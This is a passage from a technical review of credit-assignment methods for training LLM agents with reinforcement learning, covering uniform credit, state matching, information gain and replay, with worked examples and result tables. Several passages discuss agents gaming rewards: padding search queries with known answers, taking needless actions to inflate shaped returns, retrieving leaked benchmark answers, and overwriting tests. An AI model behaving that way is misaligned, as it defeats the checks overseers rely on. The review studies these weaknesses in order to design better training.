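The accounts of tool credit and falling probability both start with an update that punishes good calls in failed attempts. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, failed attempts then grow longer as the agent retries. But Deng and colleagues saw collapse while response length and the rate of valid searches stayed nearly constant, so collapse does not require longer attempts. The tools may explain the difference, since faulty Python code returns an error that the agent can respond to by retrying, while a poor search usually just returns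 unhelpful documents.

The marker explanation is harder to reconcile with negative tool credit. If training discourages tool calls, the marker that opens a call should become rarer, yet Hao and colleagues found that it came to dominate. Neither study tests this, but both could be true if training damages the contents of calls more than the decision to start one. That would fit the mathematics runs, where tool use held steady while execution success fell.

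Entropy fell when models settled into the echo trap, rose sharply before the search agents collapsed, and can stay steady during template collapse. These patterns can't all describe the same process at the same stage, but different runs can fail in different ways, so it would be a mistake to treat any one failure as the general cause. A good test would track all the proposed warning signs in the same runs and apply one remedy at a time.

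### The case for uniform credit

Uniform credit follows directly from the exact formula for the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right].$$

The same reward multiplies every step. The formula is still unbiased (it gives the right update on average) because good steps occur more often in successful attempts.

Suppose the agent looks up the booking in half of its attempts. It succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts with the lookup and 10 per cent without, or 20 per cent overall. If the advantage is the reward minus 0.2, the lookup gets +0.8 in 30 per cent of cases and −0.2 in 70 per cent, an average of +0.1. Skipping the lookup averages −0.1. Training therefore discourages the lookup in most of the attempts that include it, but encourages it overall.

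Giving every step the same credit makes the training signal noisy. In this example, it takes about 30 attempts of each kind for the difference in success rates to reach twice its standard error, but a group of eight has only about four of each.

Uniform credit also takes little extra compute, since it needs no second model, extra attempts or judge. The agent can still exploit any weakness in the outcome check, but it can't earn more by making individual steps look good to a critic.

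Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, extend this argument to training in which the policy has changed slightly since it produced the attempts. The exact correction multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens, which makes it extremely noisy. If each ratio is $1+\delta_t$ with $\delta_t$ small, then

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1+\sum_t \delta_t,$$

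so correcting each token separately, with the same reward on all of them, gives nearly the same gradient. The approximation gets worse as differences accumulate. If every $\delta_t$ is 0.001, the product for 100 tokens is 1.105 and the approximation 1.1, but for 1,000 tokens they are 2.72 and 2. Real differences partly cancel, but long agent trajectories leave more room for error.

The two policies can differ even before an update, because the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Zheng and colleagues tested a correction for this difference with a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without tools. The basic policy gradient with the correction was the most stable and performed best. Without the correction, training collapsed quickly. When they reused each batch for several updates, they also needed clipping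 and a technique that keeps the model's internal routing fixed.

### Normalisations that break the guarantee

Common changes to the formula affect the average update in different ways.

| Change | Effect on the average update |
|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean | Same direction, smaller by a factor of $(G-1)/G$ |
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | More weight on tasks the agent nearly always solves or fails |
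| Divide by the attempt's own length | Less weight on each token of a long attempt |
| Count rewards by turn when computing the mean | Biased in small groups, because long attempts pull the mean towards their own reward |
| Divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch | Relative weights within the batch unchanged |

With large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation makes training maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ on each task instead of the success rate $p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so progress on a task with a 2 per cent success rate counts about 3.6 times as much as equal progress on a task with a 50 per cent rate.

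Dividing by length gives each token of an 800-token failure a quarter of the penalty that each token of a 200-token failure gets, so the agent has less reason to avoid long failures than short ones. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, dividing by length kept training stable but lowered performance.

Length weighting turned tool credit negative in 73.6 per cent of batches, but a negative total is not evidence that the average update is wrong. The plain policy gradient weights every token equally, and weighting every attempt equally instead introduces bias. A negative total can still do harm in a finite batch, because lowering the probability of the calls the agent tried shifts probability to calls it didn't try, including malformed ones. If this shift damaged the calls in the mathematics runs, larger groups should reduce the damage even with uniform credit.

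## Comparing turns and repeated states

The alternatives to uniform credit that add the least computation use only trajectories already collected during training. They score a step by, for example, comparing it with other actions taken from the same state, or measuring how much the step changes the model's probability of the right answer.

### Separate advantages for separate turns

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole turn as one action. The agent answers trivia questions in two turns. It can search Wikipedia once, and then it must answer. The search turn earns 0.2 if the call runs and another 0.5 if an accepted answer appears in the results. The outcome reward gives 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the final answer contains an accepted one, and up to 0.4 for correct formatting.

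The training program normalises the two rewards separately within each group, which gives trajectory $i$ a turn advantage $\hat A_i^T$ and an outcome advantage $\hat A_i^O$. The two turns then receive

$$\hat A_{i,1} = \hat A_i^T + \lambda \hat A_i^O, \qquad \hat A_{i,2} = \hat A_i^O,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the final result counts towards the search. (Zeng and colleagues call this MT-GRPO, but it isn't the variant of that name in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*.)

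An invented group of four shows how this differs from adding both rewards into one total. Each reward is 0 or 1, and $\lambda = 1$.

| Attempt | Merged rewards, both turns | Separate, search turn | Separate, answer turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful search, right answer | +1.41 | +2 | +1 |
| Useful search, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Useless search, right answer | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Useless search, wrong answer | −1.41 | −2 | −1 |

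When rewards are merged, the reward for a useful search cancels out the penalty for the wrong answer that follows it, so training doesn't discourage the wrong answer. Computing separate advantages for the search and the answer fixes this.

Zeng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model in three ways. The percentages below follow from the average rewards they report.

| Training | Search ran (%) | Answer in search results (%) | Exact match (%) |
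|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 18.7 | 4.7 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both rewards, merged | 100.0 | 74.5 | 33.5 |
| Both rewards, separate advantages | 100.0 | 78.5 | 50.1 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines fail to call tools and reach only 20 to 30 per cent exact match. The detailed results don't fit this, because the merged baseline always ran its search and scored 33.5 per cent, while the other baseline scored zero.

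Much of the improvement may come from the added turn reward. Adding it raised exact match by 33.5 points, and then dividing the credit added another 16.6. The 33.5 points may overstate the effect of the turn reward, because the model trained on outcomes alone ended up worse than the untrained model. Its training had probably collapsed, and a stable run might have scored well above zero. The 16.6 points don't measure the division of credit alone, because normalising the rewards separately also changes how heavily the search reward counts. The two models with search rewards found the answer in their searches almost equally often, so most of the 16.6-point gain came from the answer turn, which is consistent with the invented example.

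The search reward also brings back the risk of reward hacking. An agent that can already answer the question can put the answer in its query, and the results will probably contain it. The search then receives the full 0.7 although it added no new information. Making the reward smaller wouldn't help, because the normalisation cancels its size.

### GiGPO: comparing actions from the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO; Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) needs no reward for individual turns. Attempts at the same task start in the same place and often return to the same web page or room. If the agent takes different actions from there in two attempts, the later results give some evidence about which action was better.

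The method has five steps:

1. Sample a group of trajectories and give each its usual GRPO advantage, $A^E$.
2. For every step, add up the rewards from there to the end, discounting later ones: $R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t} r_k$.
3. Collect all steps that start from an identical state, whether they come from different trajectories or the same one.
4. Within each collection, subtract the mean return and divide by the standard deviation. This gives the step advantage $A^S$.
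5. Give each step the sum $A = A^E + \omega A^S$. Feng and colleagues set $\omega = 1$.

Suppose the agent in the flight task makes three attempts on an airline's website, and each reaches the page that lists the traveller's bookings. Attempt A opens the next flight, checks the weather there and answers correctly. Attempt B opens an old flight, returns to the bookings page, opens the next flight and also answers correctly. Attempt C opens the old flight and reports the weather in the wrong city. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the four visits to the page score as follows.

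| Visit | Action | Return | $A^S$ | $A^E$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open next flight | 0.90 | +0.65 | +0.71 | +1.36 |
| B, first visit | Open old flight | 0.81 | +0.42 | +0.71 | +1.13 |
| B, second visit | Open next flight | 0.90 | +0.65 | +0.71 | +1.36 |
| C | Open old flight | 0.00 | −1.72 | −1.41 | −3.14 |

Opening the next flight averages +1.36, and opening the old one averages −1.00. B's wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the attempt recovered, but that advantage is smaller than the right click's. The returns of B's two clicks differ only because of the discount, and with $\gamma = 1$ both would be 1.

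The discount also favours speed. If every attempt in a group succeeds, plain GRPO provides no learning signal, but GiGPO still favours actions that led to success sooner. After normalisation, even a one-turn difference can have a large effect, so the agent may learn to skip a worthwhile check. If every attempt fails, all returns are zero and neither method provides a learning signal.

In ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, more than 65 per cent of states occurred at least twice within a group. Early in training, more than a fifth of the collections contained ten or more steps, partly because the agent kept repeating itself. The extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration.

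On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a success rate of about 86 per cent with GiGPO, compared with 72.8 per cent with GRPO. A seven-billion-parameter model reached about 90 per cent with GiGPO, compared with 77.6 per cent with GRPO. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, the smaller model's success rate was 56.8 per cent with GRPO and between 65.0 and 67.4 per cent with GiGPO, depending on whether the method divided by the standard deviation. The larger model's was 66.1 per cent with GRPO and between 72.8 and 75.2 per cent with GiGPO.

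Later experiments support the ALFWorld gain better than the WebShop one. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from another paper in which the smaller model scored 77.9 per cent on ALFWorld with GRPO and 90.9 with GiGPO. On WebShop, it scored 71.4 with GRPO and 73.8 with GiGPO. That GRPO score is higher than GiGPO's in the original experiments, so much of the original WebShop gain may have come from a weak GRPO baseline.

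### HGPO: the same state with a different history

When the agent returns to the bookings page in attempt B, it has already seen that the old flight is wrong. In attempts A and C, it reached the page without this information. If the prompt includes recent steps, the model has different information on B's return visit, so comparing all four visits can give a biased result.

He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, address this with a method called HGPO, which compares each step within several groups. Group 0 contains all steps with the same current state. Group 1 also requires the same previous state, and so on up to the $K$ previous states in the prompt. If $A_k$ is the step's advantage within group $k$, the final advantage is

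$$A^H = \sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k A_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{(k+1)^\alpha}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}(j+1)^\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $K = 2$, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the closest matches count most. In the bookings example with $K = 1$, attempt A's click scores +0.65 in the wide group and +0.81 in the narrow one, which leaves out B's second visit. Their weighted average is +0.76.

Using only steps with identical histories would avoid the bias, but there are too few of them. In WebShop with $K = 4$, 90 per cent of steps shared their current state with another step, but only 9 per cent also shared all four previous states. He and colleagues tried to train on these full matches alone, but the attempt failed.

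| Model and method | ALFWorld, familiar tasks (%) | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 | 70.1 | 56.8 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO, $K=2$ | 90.2 | 84.8 | 66.5 |
| 1.5B, HGPO, $K=2$ | 92.8 | 90.2 | 71.5 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO, $K=4$ | 93.3 | 91.5 | 73.2 |
| 1.5B, HGPO, $K=4$ | 94.9 | 92.1 | 78.1 |
| 7B, GRPO | 78.6 | 76.8 | 66.1 |
| 7B, GiGPO, $K=2$ | 93.3 | 92.2 | 77.6 |
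| 7B, HGPO, $K=2$ | 95.4 | 92.1 | 78.5 |
| 7B, GiGPO, $K=4$ | 95.6 | 95.2 | 77.8 |
| 7B, HGPO, $K=4$ | 96.0 | 94.9 | 79.3 |

HGPO raised the smaller model's scores by up to 5.4 points. It raised the larger model's by at most 2.2, and on unfamiliar household tasks the larger model did slightly worse with HGPO than with GiGPO. He et al. suggest that the smaller model takes longer, more repetitive routes, which leaves more bias to correct. Giving the smaller model four previous steps instead of two also helped, raising its WebShop score with GiGPO by 6.7 points, more than HGPO's correction added at either history length.

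The correction didn't help everywhere. On WebShop with $K = 2$, the smaller model scored 73.2 per cent when He and colleagues kept only the widest group and 71.5 with full HGPO. Adding the whole-trajectory advantage, which HGPO normally leaves out, raised the score to 76.8 but lowered results on ALFWorld. Feng and colleagues had found that removing this advantage from GiGPO caused a substantial drop on every task, so the two papers' results differ on how much it matters.

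### Deciding which states match

*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) makes explicit that GiGPO needs a rule for deciding when two states are equivalent. A rule that compares text can match states that differ or fail to match states that are equivalent. For example, a directory listing may look the same before and after the agent edits a file, although the right next action has changed. HGPO can separate these two states only if the edit falls within the last $K$ steps. Conversely, a clock or an advertisement can make two visits to the same page look different.

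*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how strict the rule for matching states should be. Its method finds steps in which the agent took the same action from the same state with the same result, and gives each of them the average of their trajectories' advantages. In the first GRPO example, the three flight lookups had advantages of +1.73, −0.58 and −0.58, so each would get +0.19. On ALFWorld, defining a state by only the latest action and result merged different situations, while requiring the last five actions and results to match left very few shared steps. Requiring the last two or three to match worked better.

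With a history of three, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on ALFWorld from 81.8 to 85.2 per cent. It gave no benefit with groups of four attempts, probably because they contained too few shared steps. Exact text matches were not practical in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and computer apps, so Li and colleagues compared steps by meaning, using numerical representations of the text. Success on the ordinary test tasks rose from 61.5 to 66.2 per cent.

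A method can also assign credit from the environment's replies, without any matching. In ALFWorld, the reply "Nothing happens" usually means that an action was useless, while "You open ..." suggests progress. Huo and colleagues raise or lower a step's return based on such phrases, and lower it further after several unproductive steps in a row. An agent could exploit this by opening drawers it doesn't need. This would raise its return only in successful attempts, because the method multiplies the return and a failed attempt's return stays at zero.

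### Credit for command-line actions

Exact state matches are especially rare when an agent works through a command line. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, point out that nearly every observation can be unique because it depends on the files and on everything the agent has done to them. Their method, Action Advantage Assignment (A³), compares commands instead of states.

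A parser converts each command $a$ into a sequence of symbols $\sigma(a)$ that records its structure, the program it runs and a normalised form of its arguments. The distance between two commands is

$$d(a_i,a_j) = \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(\sigma(a_i),\sigma(a_j))}{\max(|\sigma(a_i)|,|\sigma(a_j)|)},$$

where Lev is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Searching one log for "error" and another for "timeout" should give a small distance, even though the two commands print completely different text.

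A³ uses this distance for two comparisons. In the first, it groups attempts that ran similar commands at the same turn and subtracts the average reward of the others in the group from each attempt's reward. This can't show which kind of command is better, because the differences within each group add up to zero.

The second comparison can. It treats attempts with similar earlier commands as being in the same abstract state $S$, and those that then run similar commands as taking the same branch $\mathcal K$. The score for a step is

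$$\delta = V(\mathcal K) - V(S),$$

where $V$ is the average final reward. Suppose four attempts reach the same abstract state. Two search the log and both succeed, while two edit a file immediately and only one succeeds. The state's average is 0.75, so searching scores +0.25 and editing −0.25. The method adds discounted scores from later turns, gives small sets less weight, and combines both comparisons with a whole-trajectory advantage.

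Su and Wen trained a 14-billion-parameter model with each method, using groups of four and at most six turns. GSPO, which is related to GRPO, gives every step the same credit. The table shows five of the nine task types.

| Task | Untrained (%) | GSPO (%) | GiGPO (%) | HGPO (%) | A³ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShellOps, finding information | 26.0 | 25.5 | 24.0 | 23.5 | 46.5 |
| ShellOps, editing files | 7.1 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 26.5 |
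| DataBench, questions about tables | 63.7 | 70.1 | 56.8 | 44.3 | 74.1 |
| EHRCon, checking medical records | 61.5 | 45.6 | 59.3 | 54.1 | 66.7 |
| AgentBench, operating system | 57.9 | 61.4 | 54.5 | 46.9 | 58.6 |

A³ beat the other training methods on eight of the nine types. GiGPO scored below the untrained model on five and HGPO on six. Feng and colleagues note that GiGPO reduces to GRPO when no states repeat, but HGPO in its normal form gives a step without a match an advantage of zero. This may explain some of HGPO's low scores. Scarce matches can't be the only problem, though, because GSPO doesn't depend on matches and still fell below the untrained model on three types.

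Comparing syntax can also miss important differences between actions. The commands for deleting the right file and the wrong one are almost identical. If the important difference is in an argument, as in weather queries for Lisbon and London, A³ may put the good and bad actions in the same branch.

### IGPO: how much a turn raises the probability of the answer

For questions with a known answer, training can score a turn without finding a similar one. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), append the correct answer to the trajectory after each turn and measure how probable the model makes it. If the answer consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$, and $\tau_{\le t}$ is the question and everything up to the end of turn $t$, the average log-probability is

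$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid \tau_{\le t}, y_{<j}),$$

and the turn's score is the change, $r_t = \ell_t - \ell_{t-1}$. The final turn gets an outcome reward instead, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

Suppose the correct answer to the flight question is a single token. Its probability is 0.05 at the start, 0.10 after the flight lookup and 0.80 after the forecast for Lisbon. The lookup scores $\log(0.10/0.05) \approx 0.69$ and the weather query scores $\log(0.80/0.10) \approx 2.08$. If the agent requests the forecast for London instead and the probability drops to 0.08, that query scores −0.22, but the lookup still scores 0.69. Attempts can therefore receive different scores even if they all fail.

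The training program normalises the gains and the outcome rewards separately within each group, then gives each turn's tokens the sum of the normalised scores from that turn to the end. Before normalisation, the gains are changes in a potential, as in potential-based shaping. But the agent keeps its final potential, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply. *TIPS* uses potential-based shaping for its turn rewards, computed from the probability that a separate teacher model assigns to the answer.

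Wang, Dai and colleagues trained search agents on question answering and measured the average F1 score over seven datasets.

| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both (IGPO) | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The smaller model gained twice as much, which fits the idea that gains are largest when many groups contain only failures. PPO scored 51.5 with the larger model. IGPO also beat a GiGPO result of 47.2, but that figure came from a different paper, so the comparison isn't controlled.

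### Guesses and leaked answers

Wang, Dai and colleagues found that training on information gain alone did slightly better than GRPO, and they conclude from this that the score is not subject to reward hacking. The result shows only that training didn't collapse on these datasets. The score measures whether the answer became more probable, which can happen for reasons other than evidence.

Each turn contains the agent's reasoning as well as the tool result. If the agent writes down a correct, confident guess before searching, the probability of the answer rises sharply and the turn gets a high score even if the search found nothing. But if the model already gives the answer a probability of 0.90, a search that raises it to 0.95 scores only 0.05. Normalisation can make that score negative, so training may discourage a useful check. *Dr. Free* (2026), which uses a similar score to choose training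 questions, also notes that a small gain can mean either that the passage was unhelpful or that the model already knew the answer.

A leaked answer distorts credit the most, because a page containing it can raise the probability of the correct answer almost to 1 in a single turn. *Glasseek* (2026) documents search agents that retrieved a benchmark's reference answers directly or found earlier agents' solutions. IGPO would give such a search more credit than any legitimate step towards the answer.

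Failed attempts can also receive substantial gains. *CIGPO* (2026), which applies the idea to agents that read evidence, reports an average total gain of 4.06 for correct answers, 2.10 for wrong answers, and 2.97 for attempts with invalid formatting. Some of this is deserved credit for useful reading before a mistake, but the totals don't distinguish it from gains unrelated to evidence.

The need for a known answer rules out most open-ended tasks. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) instead uses answers that many of the model's own attempts agree on, but this can reward a mistake that the model makes confidently and often. The method can also give little credit to a useful step. In one example from the paper, the agent had to find a date. Its first search returned documents about the wrong person, and support for the correct date fell from 0.147 to 0.019. The second search found the right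 person, but support rose only to 0.025 and didn't reach 0.810 until the agent wrote its answer. The second search therefore scored only 0.20, while the answer scored 2.79.

A better baseline removes some of these distortions. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the retrieved documents with random ones, because comparing them with an empty context would also measure the effect of a longer prompt. *Dr. Free* subtracts the highest probability the model reaches from shortcut contexts, which don't contain the full evidence. This lowers the score for questions the model can already answer by guessing. Neither comparison would catch a leaked answer, because the leaked page makes the answer more probable. *Glasseek* handles leaks outside the reward by filtering queries and search results for known sources and for words that identify the benchmark.

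## Replaying a decision with a different action

*Replay* gives more direct evidence of whether a step mattered than matching states or tracking the probability of the answer. A program returns to the decision, has the agent take a different action and finish the task, and compares the result with the original one. This takes extra computation for every decision tested and requires an environment that the program can restore to its earlier state.

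### Credit as a contrast

Suppose the agent in the flight task has found the Lisbon booking and asks for the weather there on 12 December. The credit for this query is the expected reward after it, minus the expected reward after some stated alternative from the same state. Zhang writes this as

$$\Delta(q,\rho) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid \text{same state},\ a'\sim q,\ \rho\bigr],$$

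where $a$ is the action taken and $a'$ is an alternative drawn from the distribution $q$. The symbol $\rho$ stands for everything that governs the rest of the attempt, including the policy that finishes it, the step limit and the verifier.

The designer chooses both $q$ and $\rho$, and the credit changes with them. Here are invented success rates for three actions after the flight lookup.

| Next action | Ordinary agent finishes (%) | Agent that rechecks the city finishes (%) |
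|---|---|---|
| Weather in Lisbon, 12 December | 90 | 95 |
| Weather in London, 12 December | 10 | 85 |
| Flight lookup again | 88 | 94 |

If the ordinary agent finishes the attempt, the Lisbon query has a credit of +80 points against the London query but only +2 against a repeated lookup. If the more careful agent finishes, the credit against the London query drops to +10, because that agent usually notices the mistake and recovers. All three figures are correct, since credit depends on both the alternative action and the agent that finishes the attempt.

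The choice of alternative also affects how training uses the credit. The ordinary advantage compares an action with the policy's average, which is the same whichever action the agent took. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting such a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, while subtracting one that depends on the action taken can change it. Comparing each action with all the *other* actions makes the baseline depend on the action, so it can bias the gradient estimate.

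| Action | Probability (%) | Success rate (%) | Credit against policy average | Credit against other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90 | 50 | +2 | +20 |
| Better | 5 | 60 | +12 | +12.6 |
| Bad | 5 | 0 | −48 | −50.5 |

If the policy can adjust each action's score separately, an update raises an action's score only if its credit exceeds the policy's average credit. When credit is measured against the policy average of 48 per cent, the average credit is zero, so the best action's score rises. When credit is measured against the other actions, the average credit is about +16. The best action's credit is positive but below that average, so training makes the action rarer.

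### Why the state has to be restored

Zhang proves two results about when such comparisons are valid. The first covers replay from a restored state. If both branches start from the same full state, both actions are possible there, and both branches finish under the same rules, then the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the contrast. Individual differences may still be very noisy.

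Replaying a decision requires restoring the environment as well as the conversation. If the agent cancelled a booking at turn 4, returning to turn 3 in the conversation leaves the booking cancelled unless the program also restores the database. Even then, the model may not behave exactly as before, because reprocessing the text is different from resuming the model's saved internal state. Zhang recommends repeating the same action from the same point several times to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed.

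The second result is that, without restoration or further assumptions, we may be unable to tell from a log even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang's proof uses a hidden coin flip, which we can adapt to the flight task. Suppose a coin lands before each attempt, and the agent uses weather service A on heads and B on tails. Every attempt succeeds, and the log records the service and the result but not the coin flip. Two different worlds would produce this log. An asterisk marks the results that occur.

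| Coin | World 1, service A | World 1, service B | World 2, service A | World 2, service B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Works* | Fails | Works* | Works |
| Tails | Works | Works* | Fails | Works* |

In world 1, A always works and B works half the time, so choosing A over B has a credit of +0.5. In world 2, the credit is −0.5. Both worlds produce identical logs, however many attempts are recorded, so no method that uses only the logs can distinguish them. But if a program restores an attempt where the coin landed heads and tries B, the result shows which world it is.

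The coin biases the comparison because the agent's choice depends on it. If the log holds everything in the model's input, the remaining variation in the agent's choices comes from random sampling, so comparing the success rates of two actions is fair. The comparison can be biased when it leaves out something that influenced the agent. GiGPO does this when it groups visits to the same web page and ignores what the agent saw earlier. HGPO tries to reduce the resulting bias.

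### What a precise contrast costs

Suppose both actions lead to success about half the time. If the program runs $n$ continuations after each action, the difference in success rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. For a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points,

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}} = 0.1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx 192.$$

Testing one alternative at every turn of a 60-turn trajectory this precisely would take about 23,000 continuations. They would average roughly half the length of the trajectory, so assigning credit in one attempt would take as much computation as running about 11,500 complete attempts. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many continuations. Such precision may be worthwhile for a few decisions, for example to check a credit method that needs less computation, but not throughout training.

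Training can use much noisier estimates, because unbiased errors tend to average out over many updates. Most methods therefore run one continuation per alternative and test only some decisions. But a single comparison is weak evidence of which action is better. If two actions each succeed half the time, the difference is still +1 in a quarter of comparisons and −1 in another quarter.

Meng and colleagues reduce the cost by predicting the credit of every action and replaying a random subset to correct the predictions. If $d$ is the predicted credit, $D$ the difference found by replay and $q$ the probability of replaying the decision, the estimate is

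$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}(D-d),$$

where $S$ is 1 if the program replays the decision and 0 if not. Suppose $d = 0.2$, $q = 0.25$ and replay would find $D = 1$. The estimate is 3.4 in a quarter of cases and 0.2 in the rest, which averages exactly 1. The prediction can be poor without causing systematic error, but a small $q$ produces occasional very large corrections.

Meng and colleagues tested this on questions that require linking several passages, and counted an answer as correct only if the agent also cited the complete evidence. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 per cent on HotpotQA and 36.8 per cent on MuSiQue. A baseline had the same access to replays but trained a step score on the results instead of correcting predictions. It scored 52.5 and 33.0 per cent.

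The selective method's advantage depended on the conditions. After a single update from the same checkpoint and replay data, its difference from a similar baseline was too small to distinguish from zero. At the largest amount of computation compared on MuSiQue, picking decisions to replay at random, with equal probability, beat the selective method. Replay also inherits the verifier's errors. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20 per cent of the verifier's labels, the MuSiQue score fell to 30.2 per cent. Likewise, an agent that passes by overwriting the tests would get positive credit for that action, because the action raises the score.

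### Giving both branches the same luck

Much of the noise comes from what happens after the decision. One branch may happen to phrase a later search well while the other phrases it badly. If both branches use the same random numbers, they are more likely to share such luck. When their rewards have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ (here an ordinary correlation, not the continuation rules), the variance of the difference is

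$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) uses this in TWICE, a method for training search agents. A language model can choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. With the right distribution of random numbers, this reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. TWICE computes the numbers from a key made up of the attempt, the turn, the line within the turn and the position within the line. It draws an alternative action with new random numbers, then reuses the original numbers in all later turns.

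The key matters because the two actions may have different lengths. If the program reused one long list of random numbers, an extra token would shift every later number, and the branches would no longer use the same numbers at the same points. With keys, the numbers line up again at the next turn, or even the next line. The average correlation was 0.57 with keys and 0.29 with a single random seed per attempt. A correlation of 0.57 would reduce the 192 continuations above to about 83.

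The savings are largest when the decision has little effect, because the branches tend to make the same later choices and get the same result. Surio and colleagues measured a correlation between the branches' results of 0.72 for decisions worth less than 5 points and 0.21 for those worth more than 40. Suppose two actions have success rates of 55 and 45 per cent. With independent luck, it takes roughly 130 pairs to identify the better action 95 per cent of the time. If shared luck were perfect, the results would differ only when the better action succeeded and the worse one failed, which would happen in 10 per cent of pairs. A sample of 30 pairs would then include at least one such case about 96 per cent of the time.

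TWICE concentrates its replays on decisions where the results are likely to differ and the continuation is short. If the alternative action is identical to the original, the difference is zero and TWICE skips the continuation. The share of such cases rose from 5.2 to 29.4 per cent during training. TWICE divides each measured difference by the probability of testing that decision, then adds the result to the trajectory's GRPO advantage.

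The table gives average exact-match scores over seven question-answering datasets. The last column comes from an audit of 1,036 decisions, which compared each method's credit for a decision with a reference estimate from 128 continuations. Among decisions worth at least 5 points, the audit counted those where the method's credit had the wrong sign. VinePPO estimates the success rate before and after each turn by running independent continuations from both states.

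| Method | Tokens generated (GRPO = 1) | 3B model (%) | 7B model (%) | Credit with wrong sign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 37.4 | 42.0 | 31.8 |
| GRPO with twice the attempts | 2.0 | 38.1 | 42.7 | not reported |
| VinePPO | 3.2 | 40.8 | 44.8 | 18.6 |
| Replay with independent luck | 1.7 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 21.7 |
| TWICE | 1.7 | 42.7 | 46.5 | 6.9 |

Shared randomness accounts for much of TWICE's lead over ordinary replay. When Surio and colleagues made the randomness independent but kept the rest of the method, the 3B model's score fell from 42.7 to 41.2 per cent.

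The drop in wrong signs overstates the improvement, because many of the wrong signs became ties. With shared luck, 71 per cent of the pairs used in training tied, 7 per cent had the wrong sign and 22 per cent had the right one. With independent luck, 48 per cent tied, 22 per cent were wrong and 30 per cent were right. TWICE therefore produced fewer correct signs, but when a pair did not tie, its sign was right about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent with independent luck. The reference itself probably has the wrong sign for some decisions near the 5-point threshold, because with 128 continuations and success near 50 per cent, its standard error is at least 4 points.

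The method works best with tools that return the same result for the same request. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced 30 per cent of retrieved passages, the correlation fell to 0.36, though TWICE still beat independent replay by 1.7 points. They tested agents that made at most eight searches. Longer continuations give the branches more chances to diverge, so the savings may be smaller for an agent that works for dozens of turns.

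### Branching while collecting attempts

A training program can also build comparisons into the attempts it collects by running an attempt partway, splitting it into several continuations, and training on all of them. Suppose four attempts at the flight question share the flight lookup. Two continue with a query about Lisbon and succeed, and two continue with a query about London and fail. With rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure, the advantages are also +1 and −1. Averaging the advantages over the attempts that contain each action gives 0 for the shared lookup, +1 for the Lisbon query and −1 for the London query. The lookup is no longer penalized for the failures, but it gets no positive credit either, because every attempt included it.

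*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Tree-GRPO. It starts with several independent attempts, picks random steps in each, and generates new continuations from the text up to each of those steps. Each trajectory's advantage is the sum of two comparisons, one with trajectories from the same starting attempt and one with all trajectories for the task.

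Branching from an existing attempt saves computation because the branches reuse its earlier steps. A branch from a random step takes about half as much computation as a full attempt, on average, so one attempt plus two branches takes about as much as two full attempts but yields three trajectories. These trajectories are less varied than those from separate attempts because they share early decisions. If the agent only searches a fixed collection, it is reasonable to continue from the text alone, since searching doesn't change the collection. If the agent had edited files, the program would also have to restore them to their state at the branching step.

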